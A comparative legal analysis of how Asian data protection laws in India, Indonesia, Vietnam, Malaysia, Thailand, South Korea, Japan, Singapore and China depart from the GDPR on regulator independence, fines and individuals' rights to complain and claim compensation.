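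Earlier Indian drafts were closer to Europe's model. In 2018 an expert committee under a retired Supreme Court judge, B. N. Srikrishna, proposed five-year terms for the regulator's members and a selection panel led by the chief justice or another Supreme Court judge. Its draft allowed security exemptions only if they were necessary, proportionate and authorised by a law passed by parliament. The government's 2019 bill had senior officials select the members and let the government exempt agencies by order. Since the drafters already had stronger text and removed it, this is unlikely to be the careless copying that Miller expects when drafters only want to save effort.

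The provisions that establish the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, and an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) confirmed that the appointments were not final on 14 November. Companies could already apply to the Board for registration as "consent managers", services through which people control who may use their data (Rijo, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, 2026). The rules require a third of the Board's members for a meeting, so the Board cannot meet to approve an application until someone takes office.

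The delay has so far done less harm than it might seem. Most duties on companies, the penalties and nearly all the Board's powers begin only in May 2027, as does the section that calls the Board independent. Even a full Board could therefore have decided few cases by now. But Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, pointed to a growing number of court decisions that refer litigants to the Board, and these people have nowhere to take their cases. The Board cannot function until new members are appointed, and even then they would have short terms, need government approval for their staff and have no power to start a case.

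### Indonesia's missing agency

Indonesia's parliament passed its Personal Data Protection Law in September 2022, and the law became fully enforceable in October 2024. It provides for a supervisory institution established by and answerable to the president, and leaves the details to a presidential regulation. The law does not give the regulator's leaders fixed terms or protect them from dismissal, and it does not forbid others to give the regulator instructions. The regulator's independence therefore depends almost entirely on the presidential regulation, which a later president could change without parliament.

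The decree has taken four years so far. According to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026), officials worked on a draft from late 2022 to 2024. The president gave formal permission to proceed in March 2025, ministries discussed the text until September, and the law ministry then began checking it against other laws. On 4 November 2026 the communications ministry announced that the final draft was with the president. The ministry supervises personal data until the agency exists, and was preparing a task force for the handover.

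The agency may remain close to that ministry. Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026) quotes the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, as saying that it would work independently "across all its structures" but send its reports to the president through the ministry. The ministry might only forward an annual report. But if it can see files on open cases or hold reports back, the arrangement would resemble the one the EU's Court rejected in Austria. The wording of the decree should make clear which role the ministry will have.

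An attack in Indonesia in June 2024 illustrated the risk of leaving supervision with the communications ministry. Criminals encrypted a temporary national data centre, disrupting more than 200 public bodies, including the immigration service. The ministry was responsible for the data centre and was also the closest thing the country had to a data protection regulator, so any serious investigation would have required it to examine its own conduct.

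Indonesia's government has made more progress on the detailed rules than on the agency. In July 2026, *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (Paulger, 2026) still listed both as missing. By September, *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* (Untari, 2026) referred to Government Regulation 33 of 2026, which implements the law. Sri Lanka, by contrast, has a data protection authority, which has drafted guidance on transfers abroad, but Paulger reports that the law it should apply is on hold while the government amends it.

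### Regulators in or near a ministry

Vietnam gave the regulator's job to its police ministry. The Ministry of Public Security already administered a 2023 decree on personal data, and it kept the main role under the data protection law that took effect in January 2026. Companies must file assessments of their data use with the ministry's cybersecurity department. Its officials belong to a ministerial hierarchy, so Vietnam has no equivalent of the GDPR's bans on giving the regulator instructions and on outside control of its staff.

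Vietnam kept a regulator but did not make it independent. The regulator is the police ministry, which also runs the national population database and whose officers use personal data in investigations. This makes it one of the country's largest users of the data it supervises. The law applies to state bodies, but a citizen who objects to how the police handled a file has to rely on the ministry to find fault with itself.

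Malaysia's law has a commissioner, but the minister appoints them, can dismiss them at any time and can issue general directions they must follow. The law does not apply to the federal or state governments, so a private hospital that leaks patients' records can face an investigation under it, but the health ministry cannot.

When Malaysia's lawmakers amended the country's data protection act in 2024, they raised the penalties and added two requirements found in the GDPR, to appoint data protection officers and to report breaches. They did not change the minister's powers or the government's exemption. The amendments are stronger evidence of lawmakers' preferences than the original act, which parliament passed six years before the EU adopted the GDPR.

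Thailand's law is closer to the European model. An eight-person panel selects the chair and expert members of its Personal Data Protection Committee for four-year terms. The prime minister, the president of parliament, the ombudsman and the national human rights commission each name two of the panel's members. But the digital ministry's top civil servant is automatically the committee's vice-chair, five other senior officials have seats, and the digital minister is in charge of the act.

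Thailand weakened the regulator's independence but kept some of its power over the state. The law excludes parliament, the courts and state bodies responsible for security, which it defines broadly enough to include financial security and public safety. It covers other state bodies, and in 2025 the committee that enforces it fined a government agency after a leak. Although the law dates from 2019, the government did not appoint the committee until January 2022, and most duties took effect that June.

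### South Korea and Japan

South Korea set up its Personal Information Protection Commission in 2011, but at first it mostly reviewed policy and gave opinions. The interior ministry and the communications regulator held most of the power to investigate and punish. In 2020 parliament moved these powers to the commission and made it a central administrative agency with its own staff and budget. The commission is under the prime minister, who cannot direct its investigations or sanctions.

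The president formally appoints the nine commissioners, but political parties nominate five of them, including three from parties other than the president's. Their three-year terms are shorter than the GDPR's minimum. Commissioners can be removed only on limited grounds, such as long-term illness or a breach of their duties. The commission supervises public institutions as well as companies, though most of the law's duties don't apply to information collected for national security. These arrangements are close enough to the European model to count as preserving the independent regulator.

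Japan also began by having each ministry supervise the companies in its own sector. Its Personal Information Protection Commission opened in 2016 and took over these powers the next year. The prime minister appoints the chair and eight commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament. They serve five-year terms, exercise their authority independently by law and are protected from dismissal.

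Japan's commission began supervising national bodies only in 2022 and local governments in 2023, under a 2021 amendment. It can inspect government offices and recommend changes, but it cannot issue them binding orders as it can with companies. Japan kept the regulator's independence but gave it less power over the state than regulators have in the EU.

The table gives the position in November 2026.

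| Country | Who appoints the regulator | Reach over the state | Outcome for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The central government, after officials and experts recommend names | State bodies, unless the government exempts them | Weakened in the text; hollow until members take office |
| Indonesia | The president, under a decree still awaiting signature | Public bodies, with exceptions for security, law enforcement and some state administration | Hollow |
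| Vietnam | Nobody separately: the Ministry of Public Security is the regulator | State bodies, including the ministry itself | Dropped |
| Thailand | A committee with members from four institutions selects the chair and experts; six officials sit by right | Most state bodies, but not security agencies, parliament or the courts | Weakened |
| Malaysia | The minister | None over the federal and state governments | Dropped |
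| South Korea | The president, with five of nine members nominated by parties | Public institutions, with an exception for national security | Kept |
| Japan | The prime minister, with the consent of both houses | National and local government, through inspections and recommendations | Kept |

### Did adequacy decisions make the difference?

Japan and South Korea are also the only two of the seven with an EU adequacy decision. A French hotel chain can therefore send guest records to Seoul much as it would to Madrid. To send them to Jakarta, it would normally sign a standard contract with the recipient and check whether Indonesian law lets the authorities obtain the data in ways that undermine the contract's protections.

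Before adopting an adequacy decision, the European Commission must find that a country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It examines the country's law, its international commitments and whether an independent authority supervises effectively, so a statute alone is not enough. The EU's national regulators then give an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission reviews each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it. The Court of Justice can also annul a decision. In 2020 it annulled the one for the United States because American surveillance law gave the authorities too much access to the data.

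Le and colleagues call adequacy the GDPR's strongest incentive for other countries to align their laws. If it caused the difference in Asia, we would expect a country seeking an adequacy decision to have strengthened its regulator before receiving one, and to have focused on what the EU examines.

South Korea's talks with the EU on an adequacy decision had stalled, largely because its data protection commission lacked enforcement powers and the ministry that held them was not independent. Parliament gave the commission those powers in 2020, the talks concluded in March 2021 and the EU adopted the decision that December. But the 2020 amendments also let companies use data more freely after replacing names and other identifiers, a change that Korean industry wanted. A stronger regulator helped answer domestic critics of that change, so the EU talks were not lawmakers' only reason for strengthening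 the commission.

In Japan the order of events is less clear. The commission grew out of a smaller body that the government set up in 2014 to oversee a new national identity number. The commission opened a year before formal adequacy talks began in 2017, though Japanese officials already knew what the EU expected. The EU's decision of January 2019 covers transfers to businesses. The commission had little authority over government bodies then, and gained it three years later. So adequacy may explain why Japan kept its commission independent of the ministries, but it does not easily explain why Japan later extended the commission's authority to government bodies.

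The Philippines is a counterexample, because it has no adequacy decision from the EU. Its Data Privacy Act of 2012 created a National Privacy Commission, which the act describes as independent, with authority over government agencies. The president did not appoint the first commissioners until 2016, a delay about as long as Indonesia's has been. Within a year they had found the national election commission at fault for a leak of voters' records and recommended prosecuting its chairman. A country can therefore create a regulator that confronts the state without receiving an adequacy decision, even if it appoints the regulator years late.

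Adequacy is also a weak incentive for governments that expect to be refused it for another reason. Le and colleagues point out that the 2020 judgment created an obstacle for Southeast Asian countries whose security laws give the authorities wide access to data. Vietnam could give up control by moving supervision out of the police ministry and still be refused because of those laws. South Korea, by contrast, mainly lacked an independent regulator.

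Adequacy most likely brought change where a country was already close to the standard and traded enough with Europe to care. But Japan and South Korea are also rich democracies with capable courts, and both had part of an independent regulator before the adequacy talks. Two successes are too few to separate these causes.

Several Asia-Pacific countries have copied the GDPR's adequacy mechanism, which gives them the power to approve foreign countries as safe destinations for data, but few have used it. Paulger found that neither Thailand nor Australia had approved any country by July 2026, and Malaysia repealed its unused version in 2024. Japan and South Korea have recognised the EU. Judging another country's law requires specialist staff and a willingness to offend the countries left out, so this provision also depends on the institution that applies it.

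### Can a ministry do the job better?

One argument for making a ministry the regulator is that it already has offices, lawyers and a budget, while a new authority has to find them. Experience in Vietnam and Indonesia supports this argument. Vietnam's police ministry could receive filings as soon as the 2023 decree took effect, but Indonesia, which passed its law earlier, still has no agency. A developing country that insists on full independence from the start may go several years without a regulator, a problem similar to that of the overloaded new institutions Pritchett and colleagues describe.

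Singapore provides the best evidence for the view that a regulator can enforce the law without formal independence. Its Personal Data Protection Commission has been part of the government's media and technology authority since 2016, yet it regularly investigates companies and publishes its decisions. Formal independence also doesn't guarantee adequate funding. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in 2024 that many European regulators lacked the staff to carry out all their tasks.

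There is less evidence that regulators inside ministries are better resourced overall. Their data protection staff often share a budget with other work, so it is hard to compare their resources with those of a separate authority. A regulator that is set up quickly also may not start enforcing the law quickly. World Law Group's *Privacy & Data Protection Group Highlights Key Regulatory Developments Across Asia* (2026) noted in May that nobody had yet reported an enforcement action under Vietnam's new law, though it was then only four months old.

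The argument is also much stronger for regulating companies than for regulating the state. Singapore's law does not cover public agencies, which follow separate government rules, so its commission earned its good record in cases where its parent ministry had little at stake. A government that mainly wants to discipline private firms can reasonably start with a ministry. But an efficient ministry is a poor substitute for an independent regulator when the government itself holds people's data, because the regulator may need to investigate conduct for which its own superiors are responsible.

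## What happened to investigations and fines under Asia's GDPR-style laws?

South Korea now has a higher maximum fine than the EU and regularly fines large companies. Thailand imposed its first fine five years after passing its law. India's penalties start only in May 2027, and Indonesia has not created the agency that is supposed to impose fines. Japan's independent regulator still can't fine anyone, though an amendment passed in July 2026 will partly change that.

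### What the GDPR allows, and how the EU uses it

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can investigate an organisation and ban its uses of data. It can also audit the organisation, reprimand it, order it to comply or to tell people about a breach, or suspend its data transfers abroad. It can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them.

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violations of the basic principles, people's rights or the rules on transfers abroad. It is half that for more technical duties, including data security and breach reporting. A data breach can fall under either ceiling, because keeping data secure is also one of the basic principles. Turnover includes the whole corporate group, so a multinational can't lower its maximum by putting its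 data business in a small subsidiary.

EU countries use these powers very unevenly. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border case, which for Meta, Google and TikTok means Ireland. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper put total fines since 2018 at about €7.1 billion, more than half of it from Ireland. Other countries had to push the Irish regulator towards some of the largest fines. It proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. It proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers to the United States, but the board of European regulators overruled it, and in 2023 Meta received a record fine of €1.2 billion.

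The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of European cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, and in the Netherlands and France the share was 0.1% or less. Large cases are also slow. Ireland fined Facebook's owner in December 2024 for a breach that happened in September 2018. A new EU regulation sets deadlines for cross-border investigations but applies only from April 2027. An Asian regulator that seldom fines anyone, or takes years to do so, may therefore be no weaker in practice than some of its European counterparts.

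### Delayed starts

| Law | Passed | Most duties apply | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | 2018 |
| Thailand | 2019 | June 2022 | August 2024 |
| Indonesia | September 2022 | October 2024 | None, because the agency does not exist |
| India | August 2023 | May 2027 | None before May 2027 |
| Vietnam | June 2025 | January 2026 | None reported by May 2026 |

A gap between passing a law and applying it is normal. The GDPR gave companies two years to prepare and took effect on the date set in its text. Thailand's law was due to take effect one year after publication, but the government postponed it twice by royal decree, in May 2020 and May 2021, citing the pandemic and the burden on businesses that were not ready. India's Act left the start date to the government, which took more than two years to announce a phased start, with most duties and penalties coming last.

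Companies need some of this time. India classes some organisations as "significant data fiduciaries" because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they hold. World Law Group notes that these organisations must appoint a data protection officer, assess their impact every year and hire independent auditors. All organisations will have to report breaches to the Board within 72 hours. But until May 2027, a company that loses its customers' data through carelessness faces no penalty under the Act.

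### Fixed caps and shares of revenue

India's first drafts, the expert committee's in 2018 and the government's bill in 2019, copied the European formula by allowing fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A 2022 draft replaced the percentage with a fixed cap of 5 billion rupees. The 2023 Act halved that to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to protect data, and set a maximum of 2 billion for failing to report a breach. The government can raise these amounts to at most twice their original level without a new act of parliament. The move away from the European formula was deliberate, as it was with the Board's independence.

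Indonesia kept the GDPR's link between fines and company size but halved the rate, to 2% of annual revenue. No one can impose these fines yet, because only an agency that hasn't been set up has the power to do so.

Vietnam can fine companies up to 5% of the previous year's revenue, a higher percentage than Europe's maximum, but only for violating the rules on sending data abroad. Paulger lists these fines among the signs that enforcement in the region is getting tougher. A company that sells personal data illegally can be fined up to ten times what it earned from the sale, and for most other violations, including poor security, the maximum is 3 billion dong, or a little over $100,000. The 5% is of revenue, not of profits as World Law Group describes it, so for a retailer with thin margins, the fine could be more than a year's profit.

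Malaysia's 2024 amendments to its data protection law raised the maximum fine from 300,000 ringgit to 1 million, roughly $250,000. The fine is a criminal penalty, so the commissioner cannot impose it and prosecutors have to win a case in court.

### One breach under five laws

Suppose a retailer has steady revenue of €2 billion a year, all from one online shop. Through gross negligence, it leaks the names and addresses of 12 million people from the shop's customer database. It reports the leak on time and has no earlier violations. The table shows its maximum fine under the GDPR and four Asian laws, at round exchange rates of 100 rupees and 30,000 dong to the euro.

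| Law | Calculation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, since September 2026 | 10% of €2 billion | €200 million |
| GDPR | 4% of €2 billion | €80 million |
| Indonesia | 2% of €2 billion | €40 million |
| India, from May 2027 | Fixed cap of 2.5 billion rupees | €25 million |
| Vietnam | Fixed cap of 3 billion dong | €0.1 million |

South Korea's 10% ceiling applies here because the leak affected more than 10 million people and the firm was grossly negligent. For ordinary carelessness, the Korean ceiling would be 3%, or €60 million, which is less than the EU's. A European regulator that relied only on the technical duty to secure data could fine the firm at most 2%, or €40 million. In Vietnam, the retailer could be fined up to €100 million for illegally sending the records abroad, a thousand times the maximum for losing them.

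The size of the company matters even more. If the retailer were ten times as large, its maximum fine would rise to €800 million under the GDPR but stay at €25 million in India, or about 0.1% of its revenue. For a firm with revenue below €625 million, India's ceiling is higher than the EU's, because 4% of €625 million is €25 million. A fixed cap is therefore a serious threat to a medium-sized Indian company but a small cost for the multinationals that hold the most data.

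The example also assumes that the retailer earns all its revenue in one country. The GDPR counts a multinational's worldwide turnover, but Indonesia's statute does not specify whether to include revenue earned abroad.

### Japan's orders without fines

Japan's commission has long worked without fines. It could advise a company, recommend changes and then issue an order, but A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* confirms that it could not impose a monetary sanction directly. A company that defied an order risked prosecution and a criminal fine of up to ¥100 million, well under €1 million, but one that stopped the violation after a recommendation normally paid nothing. In March 2024, for example, the commission issued a recommendation to LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app, after a leak of several hundred thousand records.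 The company reported back on its improvements and paid no fine.

Large Japanese companies usually comply with a public recommendation, partly because it embarrasses them, and the commission avoids years of litigation. But a company that cares less about its reputation has little to lose from a first violation. The EU granted Japan its adequacy decision in 2019 without requiring administrative fines. The prospect of that decision may have helped protect the commission's independence, but it did not lead to the commission gaining the power to fine.

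On 10 July 2026, parliament passed an amendment that does so, and the government promulgated it a week later, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). It should take effect by July 2028. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the same amendment loosens restrictions on using personal data to develop AI. South Korea made a similar exchange in 2020.

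Japan's new fine differs from the European one in purpose. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes it as a surcharge equal to the financial gain from violating certain provisions, imposed when a company did not take enough care to prevent the violation. According to Adnkronos' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026), the government is targeting businesses that "repeatedly commit serious violations". The surcharge could work against a broker who sells lists of names, because it takes away the profit. It would do little to the hacked retailer in the example, which gained only what it had saved on security. The commission's new power to issue an emergency order when harm is imminent, without making a recommendation first, may be more useful against careless companies. The commission will also be able to order a company to tell the people affected.

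### Thailand's first fines

Thailand's data protection committee announced its first fine in August 2024. An online retailer had leaked customer data, which criminals then used for fraud. The committee fined the retailer 7 million baht, about $200,000, for poor security, for failing to report the breach in time and for having no data protection officer. The legal maximum for a single violation is 5 million baht, so the committee had to combine fines for several violations to reach this total.

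A year later it announced eight more fines in five cases, which brought the total to about 21.5 million baht, or $660,000. One went to a private hospital whose patient records had ended up as bags for street snacks. Another, of about 153,000 baht, went to a state agency after a leak of data on more than 200,000 people, and the agency's software contractor was fined the same amount.

The fines are small enough for a bank or telephone company to pay easily, but they show that Thailand's law is being enforced, as India's and Indonesia's are not yet. Despite two postponements and the late appointment of its members, the committee received reports, investigated, and punished both a public body and contractors who handled data for others. Like Japan's duty of loyalty for company directors, Thailand's law came into use late, but it took five years rather than almost forty.

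### South Korea's large fines

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won in 2022. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, 134.8 billion won, about $97 million. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* (2025) reports that the commission based the amount on the company's large revenue, the severity of its security failures and the fact that those failures directly caused the leak. The commission decided the case about four months after the company reported the attack, while Ireland took six years in its Facebook case.

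SK Telecom has sued to cancel the fine, arguing in part that it made no unjust gain from the leak. A Korean press report published by the Office of the US Trade Representative quotes the commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, as replying that such penalties exist to hold companies responsible for managing data badly. The dispute is over whether a fine may only take away profit, a choice Japan also faced. If it may only do that, a company that was hacked has almost nothing to pay.

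The commission set its next record in June 2026, when it fined Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, 624.7 billion won ($409 million). About 423.6 billion of this was for a leak that affected some 37.5 million people, in a country of about 52 million. The rest was mainly for collecting data on people's activity on other companies' sites without a legal basis. According to Digital Today, the commission based the leak fine on average sales in the three years before the incident. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) puts that average at about 36 trillion won, so the maximum fine at the 3% rate then in force was roughly 1.08 trillion. The fine for the leak was about 39% of that maximum, or 1.2% of average sales. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* gives a higher share, about half, because it compares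 the total of both fines with the maximum for one.

As a share of revenue, Korean fines are about as heavy as the EU's largest. Meta's €1.2 billion fine was roughly 1% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*, gives effective rates of about 1.4% for SK Telecom and 0.9% for KT, another telecoms company, which was fined 54 billion won in July 2026.

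KT's fine came to about 3.2 million won for each of the 16,647 subscribers involved in its leak, compared with about 11,000 won for each person in the Coupang leak. When the ceiling on fines is based on revenue, the size of the company matters more than the number of victims. The commission considered the small scale of KT's leak, but also that hackers had used the stolen data to charge about 240 million won to 368 people's phones.

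### Appeals and destroyed evidence

Coupang has asked the courts to cancel its penalties, and the early rulings are mixed. On 5 November 2026, a Seoul court refused to suspend the larger fine, which was for the leak, while the case continues (Yoon, 2026, *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty*). But it suspended the commission's corrective orders until 30 days after the judgment, so Coupang does not yet have to strengthen its security or notify affected people who were not its members (김, 2026, *법원, 쿠팡 '개인정보 유출' 4000억대 과징금 '효력 유지'*). The next day, Coupang won a suspension of a separate fine of about 200 billion won for collecting data (최, 2026, *법원, '이용자 기록 무단수집' 쿠팡 2000억대 과징금 효력 정지…왜?*).

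Coupang's parent company is listed in New York, and some American officials and members of Congress complained that South Korea was treating it unfairly. The commission imposed the fine anyway. A government that depends more on American trade or investment might have found it harder to do the same, whatever maximum fine its law allowed.

The commission opened the KT case after media reports of fraudulent phone payments, and a separate case on the operator LG Uplus after an American hacking magazine reported a data theft. India's Board could not have opened either case on that basis. The KT case also exposed a weakness in the commission's power to investigate. According to PIPC (2026), the commission's statement on the two cases, KT had deleted logs from infected servers before the investigation and then told investigators that it had no such data. The commission could not establish what had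 happened on 38 of KT's servers. LG Uplus had reinstalled or scrapped the servers involved in its case.

South Korean law punishes a company for tampering with evidence during an investigation, but has no rule against doing so beforehand. A company that finds a breach may gain by wiping its servers before an investigation begins. The commission has referred both companies for criminal investigation, and wants new powers to order companies to preserve evidence and to fine them for delay. The GDPR also has no specific penalty for destroying evidence early, although its general duty to document every breach covers part of the problem.

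The commission treats smaller cases with much less urgency. In August 2026 it fined the retailer GS Retail 12.8 billion won for leaks that had ended 18 months earlier. At the same meeting, it decided two older cases (PIPC, 2026). A dating app had to pay about 118 million won for a leak of 736 accounts in March 2023, and SK Telecom had to pay 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for late reporting of a leak from its virtual-world service that ended in January 2023. Both cases took more than three years, which is closer to the European pace.

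### The new 10% ceiling

Public anger over these leaks led parliament to vote on 12 February 2026 (Ko, Kim and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026) to raise the maximum fine, and the amendment took effect on 11 September. The maximum is now 10% of total revenue in three situations: a company repeats a violation within three years, it leaks the data of at least 10 million people, or a leak results from its failure to obey a corrective order. The first two also require intent or gross negligence. As before, the company can exclude revenue unrelated to the violation. Coupang's leak happened too early for the higher maximum to apply.

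Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) also reports that a third repeat violation now adds 80% to the fine, up from a previous maximum of 30%. A company that has invested in data protection beforehand can have the base amount cut by up to 40%. This reduction gives managers a reason to spend money before a breach, but the commission will have to distinguish spending that protects data from spending that only enlarges the compliance department.

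*Korea's PIPA*, by the legal scholar Greenleaf, still calls the South Korean act Asia's toughest data privacy law, as Greenleaf did fourteen years ago. The act now allows heavier fines for the worst cases than its European model does. The commission has yet to use the 10% ceiling on fines, and it has announced a guidance period for the new rules that runs until the end of 2027.

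## What happened to the right to complain, sue and be compensated?

From May 2027, people in India will be able to complain about a data breach under the country's data protection law, but not claim compensation under it. The law also repeals a section of an older statute that allowed some claims. Singapore lets people sue but recognises fewer kinds of harm than the EU does. China and South Korea kept the right to damages and added routes that the GDPR lacks. Victims need a claim of their own because fines, such as those South Korea imposed on Coupang and SK Telecom, go to the state.

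### The GDPR's chain of redress

Articles 77 to 82 of the GDPR, which are in the CNPD's *CHAPTER VIII*, give a harmed person five options:

- Complaint (Article 77). Anyone can complain to the regulator where they live or work, or where the violation happened. It must tell them how the case is going and how it ends.
- Court review of the regulator (Article 78). They can challenge its decision in court, or sue if it ignores the complaint or gives no news for three months.
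- A suit against the company (Article 79). They can usually sue in their own country, even if the company is based in another.
- Representation (Article 80). They can ask a non-profit association to do any of this for them, though national law decides whether it can collect damages. A country may also let associations act without being asked, but not to claim damages.
- Compensation (Article 82). They can claim for financial or other harm. The company escapes only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible".

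Nobody has to complain before suing. A separate 2020 EU directive requires member states to let approved bodies seek compensation for groups of consumers.

European regulators receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to a 2024 European Commission report. There seems to be no EU-wide count of suits for damages, but national courts regularly ask the Court of Justice how to decide them.

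### Which harms count in the EU

In one of these cases, an Austrian man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and demanded a copy of his data thirteen days later. When the firm refused, he claimed €1,000. The firm accused him of doing this systematically for the money. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union left the German court to decide whether he had, but summarised the law on non-financial harm.

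A claimant has to prove a violation, actual harm and a causal link between the two. The harm can be slight, and losing control of one's data can be enough even if nobody misuses it. But a violation alone doesn't count as harm, and a fear of misuse counts only if it is well founded given the claimant's own circumstances. People who hand over data in order to create a claim get no compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of the harm.

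In September 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that ordinary unpleasant feelings, such as worry and annoyance, can also justify compensation. heise online's *Job application data breach* describes the case, in which a jobseeker felt humiliated after a bank disclosed his failed salary negotiations to someone else in the industry.

The sums are usually small. Damages under Article 82 compensate the victim and do not punish the company. The Court repeated this in a case about a hacked trading app, according to the law firm Bristows. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for mere loss of control over scraped Facebook data. German courts also reject weak claims. In March 2026 an appeal court dismissed a claim over unwanted marketing because the claimant had shown no concrete negative consequence, according to Freshfields (2026).

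### India removes the claim to compensation

Section 43A of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligent security causes a wrongful loss or gain. It covers only sensitive data, such as passwords, bank details and medical records. A state official decides claims of up to 50 million rupees, and the civil courts hear larger ones. In 2013, Maharashtra's official ordered Punjab National Bank to pay 4.5 million rupees to a customer who had lost money to online fraud.

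The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 replaces this system in stages. The India Code text gives these provisions and dates.

| Section | Effect | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Civil courts cannot hear matters that the Data Protection Board has the power to decide | November 2025 |
| 13 | A person must first seek a remedy from the company | May 2027 |
| 15 | A person must not file a false or frivolous complaint, on pain of a fine of up to 10,000 rupees | May 2027 |
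| 27 | The Board can investigate complaints and impose penalties | May 2027 |
| 34 | All penalties go to the central government's main account | May 2027 |
| 44(2) | Section 43A of the older act is repealed | May 2027 |

The Government of India's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025) has already brought the bar on civil suits into force, but the Board cannot yet decide complaints, so the bar arguably blocks no suits currently. Section 43A remains available until its repeal in May 2027, and claims that arise before then should survive under India's general rules on repealed statutes. People who suffer a breach after the repeal will have no statutory claim to compensation, even if the Board has members by then.

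The Indian duty not to file frivolous complaints has no counterpart among the GDPR's remedies, though European regulators can refuse excessive requests or charge a fee for them. The fine for breaching the duty is small, about €100, but the Board can also order a complainant to pay costs. That risk could deter someone who suspects a leak but cannot see the company's records.

India's Act also weakens court review. People can appeal against the Board's orders to an existing telecoms tribunal, but the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's remedy for when a regulator does not respond. They would have to rely on the high courts' general constitutional power instead. The Act does not provide for collective claims either. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that Indian civil courts can hear class suits, but the bar on civil suits will prevent them for matters within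 the Board's powers.

The expert committee's 2018 draft and the government's 2019 bill both included a right to compensation, but the 2022 draft removed it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the journalist Geeta Seshu and the Software Freedom Law Centre have asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the Act, partly because victims get nothing while the government collects the penalties. In February 2026, the court declined to suspend the Act while it considers a group of such petitions. It heard arguments on 7 August, when the government had not yet filed its reply, according to Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*.

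### Singapore allows suits for distress

Under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012, anyone who suffers "loss or damage" directly because of a violation has a right to sue, but the Act does not define those words. Michael Reed, an investor, was the first person to use the right, according to IRB Law's *Bellingham, Alex v Reed, Michael [2021] SGHC 125*. Alex Bellingham, a marketing consultant who had changed employers, had used Reed's name, email address and investment details to approach him on behalf of the new firm.

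A district court ordered Bellingham to stop using the data and to undertake to destroy it. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the High Court set these orders aside because it thought neither distress nor loss of control counted as damage. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for Reed in *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022), accepting emotional distress as damage but still excluding loss of control. SCL's *Emotional distress recognised as a form of "loss or damage"* (2022) describes this distinction as important for future claimants.

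The judges excluded loss of control because almost every violation involves some, so counting it would make the requirement to show damage almost meaningless. They also excluded trivial annoyance. The European court avoids the same problem by accepting loss of control as a type of harm but requiring claimants to prove they suffered it.

Singapore's right to damages is weaker than the GDPR's, though its act is older. If the regulator has ruled on a violation, nobody can sue over it until the time for appeals has passed. An online safety law passed in November 2025 gives some victims another route. World Law Group reports that a new commission will take complaints about 13 kinds of online harm and can order platforms to remove content. This may help a person whose address someone posts online, but the claim is mainly against the poster or the platform, not a company that leaked the address.

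### China uses prosecutors

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 makes a company liable for harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. This helps customers more than ordinary Chinese negligence law does, because they rarely know how a company secured its servers. But the rule is no stronger than the GDPR's, which also makes the company prove that it was not responsible. China's Civil Code further limits claims for distress by generally requiring mental harm to be serious.

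Article 70 of the Chinese law departs further from European law. It lets prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the internet regulator sue in the public interest when a company violates the rights of many people. In an early case that prosecutors brought under the Civil Code, the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered a man who had traded more than 40,000 people's records to apologise and pay 34,000 yuan, about what he had earned. The money was for public purposes, not for the people in the records.

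Prosecutors use this power often, and reported more than 2,000 public-interest cases on personal information in 2021 alone. In most Chinese public-interest cases, however, they press a government agency to do its job, and the case ends without a trial. The figure is therefore a better measure of prosecutors' activity than of lawsuits, and a poor measure of compensation. Prosecutors are also part of the state, so they are unlikely to be reliable opponents when a powerful state body misuses data.

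### South Korea adds fixed damages and group mediation

South Korean law also makes the company prove that it was not at fault, and it goes further than the GDPR on damages. People whose data leaks can claim up to 3 million won, about $2,000, without proving how much harm they suffered. If the company acted intentionally or with gross negligence and the victim can prove a loss, a court can award up to five times that loss.

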